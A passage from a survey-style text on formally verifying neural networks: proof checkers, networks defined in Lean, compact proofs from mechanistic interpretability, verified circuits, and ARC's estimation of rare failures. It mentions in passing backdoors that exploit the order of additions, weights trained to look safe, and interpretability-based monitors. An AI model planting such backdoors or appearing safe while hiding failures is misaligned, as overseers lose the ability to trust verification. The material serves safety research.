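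### Proofs for a small checker

When a verifier reports that there is no counterexample, it can also output a proof for a much simpler program to check.

A written proof that the spike s(x) from the section on verifiers never exceeds 1.2 for x between 0 and 3 would contain the split on the second unit and, for each of the two cases, the inequalities to add up and their multipliers. The checker has to confirm that each inequality follows from the network, that the two cases cover the whole range, and that the sums are right. It doesn't have to check how the verifier chose the split or the multipliers, so a bug in that search can waste time but can't make the checker accept a false proof.

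The verifier Marabou produces proofs of this kind as trees with a branch for each split. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number of branches can grow exponentially with the number of units, that the proofs take up a lot of memory, and that the verifier has to switch off any shortcut for which it can't yet produce a proof.

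Elboher and colleagues propose proving the property for a smaller network and then proving that the result carries over to the original. Suppose two units always output between 0.9 and 1.1, and a unit in the next layer multiplies them by 2 and 3. Together they contribute between 4.5 and 5.5 to that unit's sum. We can delete both units and add that whole range to the sum. The smaller network's possible outputs then include every output of the original, so a property that holds for all of them also holds for the original. Elboher and colleagues presented this as work in progress and had not yet measured how much it saves.

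Ladner and colleagues list requiring proofs as a long-term goal for the competition. Even then, users would have to trust the checker and the file that describes the network and the property. A proof about real numbers also may not hold for the program that runs, because the program rounds its calculations.

### Networks inside a proof assistant

The file that people verify is a weak point because it is usually a copy of the trained network, exported to another format. The conversion can change details such as how the network pads the edges of an image. If it does, the certificate covers the copy and not the network that people use.

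In *TorchLean*, George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) define networks directly in Lean, the language of the Riemann proof. The same definition is used to run a network, train it and state theorems about it. They also model 32-bit arithmetic bit by bit and prove that its basic operations give the exact result, correctly rounded, as long as nothing overflows. Lean can also check bounds from an outside verifier such as α,β-CROWN by repeating the calculation layer by layer.

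So far this works on a small scale. Lean confirmed that a single-layer classifier of 8-by-8-pixel digits classified 318 of 360 test images correctly and robustly. For a larger digit network, bounds computed in Lean proved six of 30 properties. Bounds computed on a graphics processor were good enough to prove 13, but George and colleagues don't count such results as verified until Lean has checked the bounds.

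The exact model of rounding is also slow. One step in the design of a controller took about 0.015 seconds in the usual software and about 1,212 seconds with the model's bit-by-bit arithmetic, roughly 80,000 times as long. For the 30 properties, the researchers therefore used the computer's built-in floating-point numbers. Lean's kernel can't check calculations that use them, so those results also depend on the processor and Lean's runtime software.

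George and colleagues note that the proofs also don't cover the code for graphics processors. This code is supposed to match the definitions in Lean, but for now people can only test that it does. They say the conditions that must be specified include the order of additions, which the backdoors of Szász and colleagues exploited.

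## Using a network's internal structure to prove or estimate its behaviour

Suppose a network receives four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and has to return the largest. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs, so a computer can run the network on every one. This proves the network's exact accuracy when all inputs are equally likely, for example 99.92%. With ten numbers, there are about 10¹⁸ possible inputs, which is too many to check in practice.

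Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used this task in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* to study whether knowing how a network works can replace most of the checking. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out a trained network's method from its weights. Branch and bound also avoids trying inputs one by one, but it doesn't require knowing the network's method.

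### How the network finds the largest number

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers on the task from different random starting weights. Each network has one attention layer and no ReLU units. It computes a score for each of the 64 possible answers and returns the one with the highest score. Each number in the list adds to these scores in proportion to the attention it gets, and the last number also adds a little directly.

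Two facts explain most of what the trained networks do. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. In the list 5, 9, 10, 7, the 10 gets about 76% of the attention, the 9 gets 22%, and the other two get the rest. Each number also mostly raises its own score, so 10 gets the highest score.

This account isn't exact. Copying becomes unreliable for numbers below about 7, although only 2,401 of the 16.8 million lists consist entirely of numbers from 0 to 6. The order of the list also affects the scores slightly. Removing the effect of order on attention raised average accuracy from 99.92% to 99.93%.

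### Shortening the proof

The way attention combines numbers lets us skip most of the lists. Take the list 50, 20, 33, 41 and suppose we want to show that 50 scores higher than some wrong answer, such as 12. Each number in the list adds something to the lead of 50 over 12. Attention divides these contributions by a common positive total, which can't change whether the lead is positive, so we can leave it out. If we ignore the effect of order, 50 is ahead exactly when

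L(50) + L(20) + L(33) + L(41) > 0,

where L(t) is the contribution of the number t when the last number is 41. Now consider two simpler lists, 50, 20, 20, 41 and 50, 33, 33, 41. For 50 to be ahead in both, we need

L(50) + 2L(20) + L(41) > 0

L(50) + 2L(33) + L(41) > 0.

Adding these two lines and halving the result gives the first condition, so if the network is right on both simpler lists, it is right on the original. Every list reduces this way to lists with at most three different numbers. To allow for order, the proof assumes the least favourable order.

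The work now grows with the cube of the number of possible values, however long the lists are. For ten numbers between 0 and 63, it is on the order of 64³ × 10², or 26 million, compared with 10¹⁸ possible lists.

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 versions of the proof, most of which use more of the account than this one. For instance, attention depends mainly on a number's size and hardly at all on the last number in the list, so a proof can group all sufficiently small numbers and assume the worst member each time. The table gives averages over the 151 networks. Its last column counts the values still needed to describe the network's behaviour fully, given the structure that the proof uses. For exhaustive checking, that is 64 scores for each of 64⁴ lists.

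| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proved accuracy | Values left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive checking | 2⁴⁷ (141 trillion) | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Lists with up to three different numbers | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Small numbers grouped | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| The same without regrouping | 2²¹ (2 million) | 34.9% | 2¹³ |

All four rows describe the same networks, so the lower figures result from using shorter proofs. Proving that a network is at least 99% accurate would require the exhaustive check.

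The regrouping in the last two rows deals with a problem that also makes the bounds from interval arithmetic loose. Suppose two parts of the calculation both depend on the last number in the list. For one last number they contribute 10 and 0, and for another they contribute 0 and 10. The total is always 10, but a proof that takes the lowest value of each part separately can only show that the total is at least 0. Gross and colleagues move the last number's average effect from one part to the other before taking the lowest values, which gives the correct total of 10 in this example.

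A more accurate account also gives a better bound for a proof of the same length. Some of the proofs replace the attention scores with a simplified pattern in which only the size of each number matters. These proofs tended to establish higher accuracy for networks whose real scores were closer to that pattern. The connection was loose, though. Even in the type of proof where it was clearest, closeness to the pattern explained about 41% of the variation between networks.

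This makes proof length and tightness useful for judging explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe a case where two research groups published plausible but inconsistent explanations of the same model. A proof can help choose between such explanations, because a wrong one usually needs a large allowance for everything it fails to predict. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), later work on networks that had learned group operations (such as combining rotations) found that a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound without lengthening the proof.

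### Why small unexplained errors add up

Suppose an explanation predicts 1,000 numbers inside a network, each to within 0.01, and the network then adds them up. If the errors are unrelated, about half are positive and half negative, so their sum is typically around 0.3. But a proof can't assume this, and unless someone shows why the errors can't all have the same sign, it has to allow for a total error of 10.

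Later layers can magnify this. If a layer can stretch the difference between two inputs by up to a factor K, then

error after the layer ≤ K × (error before the layer) + new error.

If each layer can multiply the error it receives by up to 3 and adds a new error of 0.01, the upper bound on the error after ten layers is about 295. The actual error might still be around 0.01.

Gross and colleagues ran into this problem with a single layer. The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices, and a simple approximation to the product has a small error. When they approximated each matrix separately to save work, the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the bound on accuracy became useless. They suspect that for many networks no short explanation exists of why such errors don't build up.

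They also had to multiply out the matrices in full to bound the part of the network that copies numbers, because they found no method that needed less computation. This fits the general pattern, since they don't fully understand how that part works.

### Finding the explanation automatically

People wrote these proofs by hand for one task at a time. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* describes how to derive a proof from a crosscoder. A crosscoder is a second network trained to reconstruct the activity in many layers of the original network from a single list of features, only a few of which are active on any input. The procedure would work for any model that has a crosscoder, and the bound on the model's error grows from layer to layer as in the formula above.

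For a whole model, the resulting bound is too loose to be useful, but the researchers get a meaningful bound for the ReLU part of a single layer in a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. One source of error is that several features usually affect the same unit. On average, the strongest feature accounted for only 30% of the total effect on a unit. The researchers raised this share to 60% by penalising such overlaps while training the crosscoder, which still reconstructed the model's activity almost as well.

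Another approach is to find a circuit, a small part of a network that produces the behaviour of interest. Researchers usually test a proposed circuit by replacing the output of every other component with a constant, such as zero, and running the network on sample inputs. If the final scores hardly change, they accept the circuit.

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) replace this test with a proof. They use α,β-CROWN to prove that the scores of the network and the circuit stay within a set tolerance of each other across a whole region. Their algorithm starts with the full network and removes components one at a time, as long as the proof still succeeds.

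They compared these circuits with ones found by testing samples, using four sets of images. All the proved circuits stayed within the tolerance throughout the region, as did between 9.5% and 46.5% of the sampled circuits, depending on the images. The proved circuits were only slightly larger, with an average of 19 components instead of 16 for one set of small colour pictures. But a proved circuit took between 3 and 50 minutes to find, compared with less than a second for a sampled one.

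A circuit may work only because the other components are held at a particular constant, such as zero. Hadad and colleagues can also prove that a circuit keeps working when those components take any values that some input in the region could produce. Only 33% to 63% of the circuits found with constants passed this stricter check.

Even a proved circuit may contain parts that do nothing useful. Suppose a network takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1, and returns the remainder when x₁ + x₁ + x₂ is divided by 2. The two copies of x₁ cancel, so the output is always x₂. Removing any one of the three terms changes the output for some inputs, which makes all three look necessary, but removing both copies of x₁ changes nothing. Hadad and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the regions, their algorithm never stops at a circuit with a removable group like this.

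A proof that a circuit matches the network could help prove other properties of the network, because a property that holds for the circuit by a wide enough margin must also hold for the network. However, the verifier has to analyse the whole network to prove the match, so this doesn't yet make large networks easier to verify. The proof also doesn't show that either the circuit or the network behaves correctly.

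*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies narrower properties, but does so for pretrained transformers. Its certificates guarantee properties of attention, such as which parts of the input an attention head weights most, for every input in a small neighbourhood. They don't directly guarantee anything about the model's answer. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that compact proofs and verified circuits still work only on small models.

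### Proving a program instead

If we could translate a network into a short program, we could try to prove the program correct with the methods that already work for software. The verifier in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* can prove properties of C-RASP programs for inputs of every length.

According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, one way people have obtained such programs is to restrict the network during training so that it can be converted into a program afterwards. Another method trains a second network to recover programs from transformer weights, but a compiler generated those weights from existing programs.

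*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) presents a method that starts from ordinary trained weights. The method first rewrites a transformer in the style of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, as a long program. This program behaves exactly like the transformer, provided that layer normalization behaves like a linear function. The method then looks for a small part of the program that can reproduce the behaviour on its own. The result is often short and readable. So far the method has worked for small transformers trained on algorithmic tasks and simple formal languages.

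The first step preserves the network's behaviour exactly if its assumption holds, while the second relies on experiments with parts of the program. This difference matters, for example, for the networks that pick the largest of four numbers. The obvious program to extract from them is "return the largest number", which can be proved correct in one line. The program is right on all 16.8 million lists, but a network that is 99.92% accurate is wrong on about 13,000 of them. The proof about the program therefore applies to the network only if someone also proves how often the two agree, which is the problem Gross and colleagues worked on.

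One way around this is to put the program into the network. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, first used a solver to verify small circuits that close quotation marks or choose the right type of closing bracket. For a model of GPT-2's size, Somani removed layer normalization, which made the model's predictions slightly worse. Somani also replaced the remaining attention heads with short programs and adjusted how the model reads their outputs. A version for quotation marks passed verification with only three connections, but extracting an exact circuit for the bracket task took all 144 attention heads. The proofs apply to the altered model on a stated set of inputs, not to the original model.

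### Estimating an average without samples

A proof has to allow for the worst way unexplained errors could combine. If an estimate is enough, we can instead assume that whatever we haven't explained behaves like unrelated noise.

Start with one ReLU unit whose input x has a standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Its average output is

∫₀^∞ x · e^(−x²/2)/√(2π) dx = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399,

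because −e^(−x²/2), whose derivative is x · e^(−x²/2), rises from −1 at x = 0 towards 0. The average of 10,000 random samples would typically be off by about 0.006, and each further decimal place would take a hundred times as many samples. The formula gives as many places as we like.

For a second layer, we need to know how the first layer's outputs are distributed. Two such units with independent inputs each have an output variance of 0.341, so the difference between their outputs, z, has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.682. Suppose z is the input to another ReLU. If z were Gaussian, that ReLU's average output would be the standard deviation of z, 0.826, times 0.399, which is 0.329. The true average is 0.282. The estimate is too high because z isn't Gaussian. For example, z is exactly 0 whenever both first-layer inputs are negative, which happens a quarter of the time.

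We can improve the estimate by tracking more than the mean and variance, which are the first two of a series of numbers called cumulants. The third measures how lopsided a distribution is, and the fourth how heavy its tails are. For a Gaussian, every cumulant from the third on is zero, so these higher cumulants measure how far a distribution is from Gaussian. Here the third is zero by symmetry, and including the fourth lowers the estimate from 0.329 to 0.313.

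The correction matters less in a wide layer, because a sum of many independent terms is close to Gaussian. If z combined 100 such pairs of units instead of one, the simple Gaussian estimate would be off by only about 0.05%.

Wu and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center turned this into an algorithm for networks with many layers. It starts with the cumulants of the input distribution. At each multiplication by weights, it calculates the new cumulants directly from the old ones. At each layer of ReLU units, it approximates the ReLU function by the first few terms of a series and works out how those terms change the cumulants. It has to track how units vary together as well as separately, which takes most of the computation.

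Their May 2026 paper compares the number of operations the algorithm needs with the number sampling needs. For a network with n units per layer and a target error of ε, sampling takes about 1/ε² runs of about n² operations each. When ε is small enough, the new algorithm takes on the order of n/ε² operations in total, which is fewer by a factor of n, ignoring constants. The proof covers networks of any fixed depth, but assumes polynomial activation functions rather than ReLU.

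The experiments used ReLU networks with 256 units per layer. With two hidden layers, the best versions of the algorithm needed about a thousand times fewer operations than sampling for the same accuracy. With four, the reduction was usually 10- to 100-fold, and more than 100-fold in some cases. With eight, the algorithm performed worse than sampling once it included fourth cumulants, although the theory predicts that it would outperform sampling again in a wider network. These figures count arithmetic operations, but the current code spends most of its running time on other steps that the researchers haven't yet optimised.

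All these networks had random weights, and their inputs followed a Gaussian distribution. Nobody had trained them to do anything.

### An estimate is not a proof

The theorem bounds the squared error averaged over networks with random weights. It gives no bound for a particular network, so an estimated failure rate of one in a billion doesn't rule out a true rate of one in a thousand.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an essay from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), uses prime factors to show how ARC's approach differs from sampling. The task is to estimate how many more of the numbers up to 2³⁰ (about a billion) have an even number of prime factors than an odd number. Suppose we check 1,000 random numbers and find 530 even cases and 470 odd ones. Sampling extrapolates this lead of 60 to all the numbers, giving an estimated lead of about 64 million. ARC's method initially presumes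 that even and odd cases are equally common and that one number's result is no evidence about another's. The unchecked numbers are therefore still expected to split evenly, so the estimated lead is 60.

This estimate rests on two assumptions that we might not be able to prove. Mathematicians have long known that even and odd cases become equally common in the long run. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the lead stays close to the size we would expect from independent coin tosses. ARC thinks that when such an assumption is false, there is a structural reason, which an estimator can take into account once someone finds it.

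ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it does not assume that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. Its matching sampling principle states that, for every type of network and every level of precision, some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks of that type. Wu and colleagues conjecture more broadly that a mechanistic method can match any way of estimating any quantity if it is also given a record of how training or some other process selected the network's weights. If they are right, we could, for example, estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play.

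### Estimating rare failures

ARC does this research mainly to estimate the risk of catastrophic failures that are too rare to show up in tests. Suppose a network fails whenever some internal sum exceeds 5, and this sum has a standard Gaussian distribution. The network would fail on about one in 3.5 million inputs, so 10,000 tests would almost certainly find no failures. Someone who knew the distribution could calculate the probability of failure without running any tests.

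Wu and colleagues tried this on random networks with three layers of ReLU units and a final threshold. They gave their algorithm about as much computing as 5,695 samples would take. For events rarer than about 1 in 5,700, that many samples give a worse estimate of the probability than guessing zero. The algorithm's typical error was under 30% of the true probability for events around 1 in 570,000, and it beat every alternative they tried until the events were nearly a hundred times rarer.

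Developers could also train a network to lower the estimate. Ordinary training adjusts weights using examples, so it doesn't correct a failure that never occurs among them. An estimate calculated from the weights can be above zero even if nobody has seen the failure, and gradient descent can then reduce it. Wu and colleagues tested this by training a small network to imitate a slightly larger random one. The method worked but was a little less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because the estimates become less reliable as the weights stop being random.

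### Trained weights and real inputs

That decline in reliability is a serious problem because training may create the kind of structure that the estimate misses. Suppose that in the example above, a separate mechanism pushes the internal sum to 6 on one input in 100,000. This hardly changes the sum's mean or variance, so a Gaussian estimate of the failure rate stays at about one in 3.5 million, while the true rate is about 35 times higher.

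Wu and colleagues suggest treating a trained network's weights as a structured part plus a random part. The estimator would need a description of the structure and could treat the rest as noise. ARC says it doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of this.

The structure may also be impossible to find from the finished weights. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn anything from its code beyond what it outputs. If someone did this to a network's weights, analysing them would be hopeless. ARC proposes to monitor the network throughout training and record structure as it forms. This requires the developer's cooperation and would not help with a finished network from an untrusted supplier.

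No formula describes real inputs, such as the questions people ask a chatbot, so ARC accepts that we have to learn about them from samples. It argues that training may have selected a network's weights to make it look safe, while nothing has selected the world's data to mislead us. We could therefore fit a distribution to the inputs and then analyse the network mechanistically under that distribution.

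In the ReLU example, suppose we know that x is Gaussian with variance 1 but not that its mean is 0. We can estimate the mean from some samples of x and calculate the average output from it, or we can run the unit on the same samples and average the results. The second method needs about 36% more samples for the same accuracy. But if x isn't really Gaussian, the first method can converge to a wrong answer however many samples we collect. A fitted distribution might also leave out the rare inputs that cause a disaster. ARC says it has spent very little time on this part of its plan.

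### Who or what finds the explanations

Critics have also asked what would count as an explanation of a large language model. Such a model predicts "Obama" after "Barack" for a reason that lies in American history rather than in the network, so an explanation has to assume some facts like this. But if it may assume any observed pattern, it could assume that the model behaves well when asked to, which is what we wanted to check.

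Researchers at ARC now answer that an explanation may assume only facts about the data and must derive from those facts everything the network computes. A method that prefers simple facts about the data could assume that "Obama" follows "Barack", but it wouldn't assume that a certain model always behaves well, because that claim is about as complicated as the model itself. They expect that explaining a model with a trillion parameters will also take about a trillion parameters, and that a computer will build the explanation during training, in a form people couldn't read. This is still a plan, since nobody has done it for a trained network of any size.

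Human-readable explanations have also been hard to complete. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced in December 2025 that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working on more immediate safety problems. Anthropic's team had long aimed to break models down into understandable parts and describe how these work together to produce behaviour. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported on December 3 that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and that the team now prioritises research likely to help safety work within about 18 months.

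A compact proof needs a nearly complete explanation of the network's internal workings, because it must use the worst case for every unexplained part. Monitoring can use a partial explanation, and Lindsey says it has become more urgent because newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. Anthropic's team has had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, and the company already bases some monitors on them. The team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.
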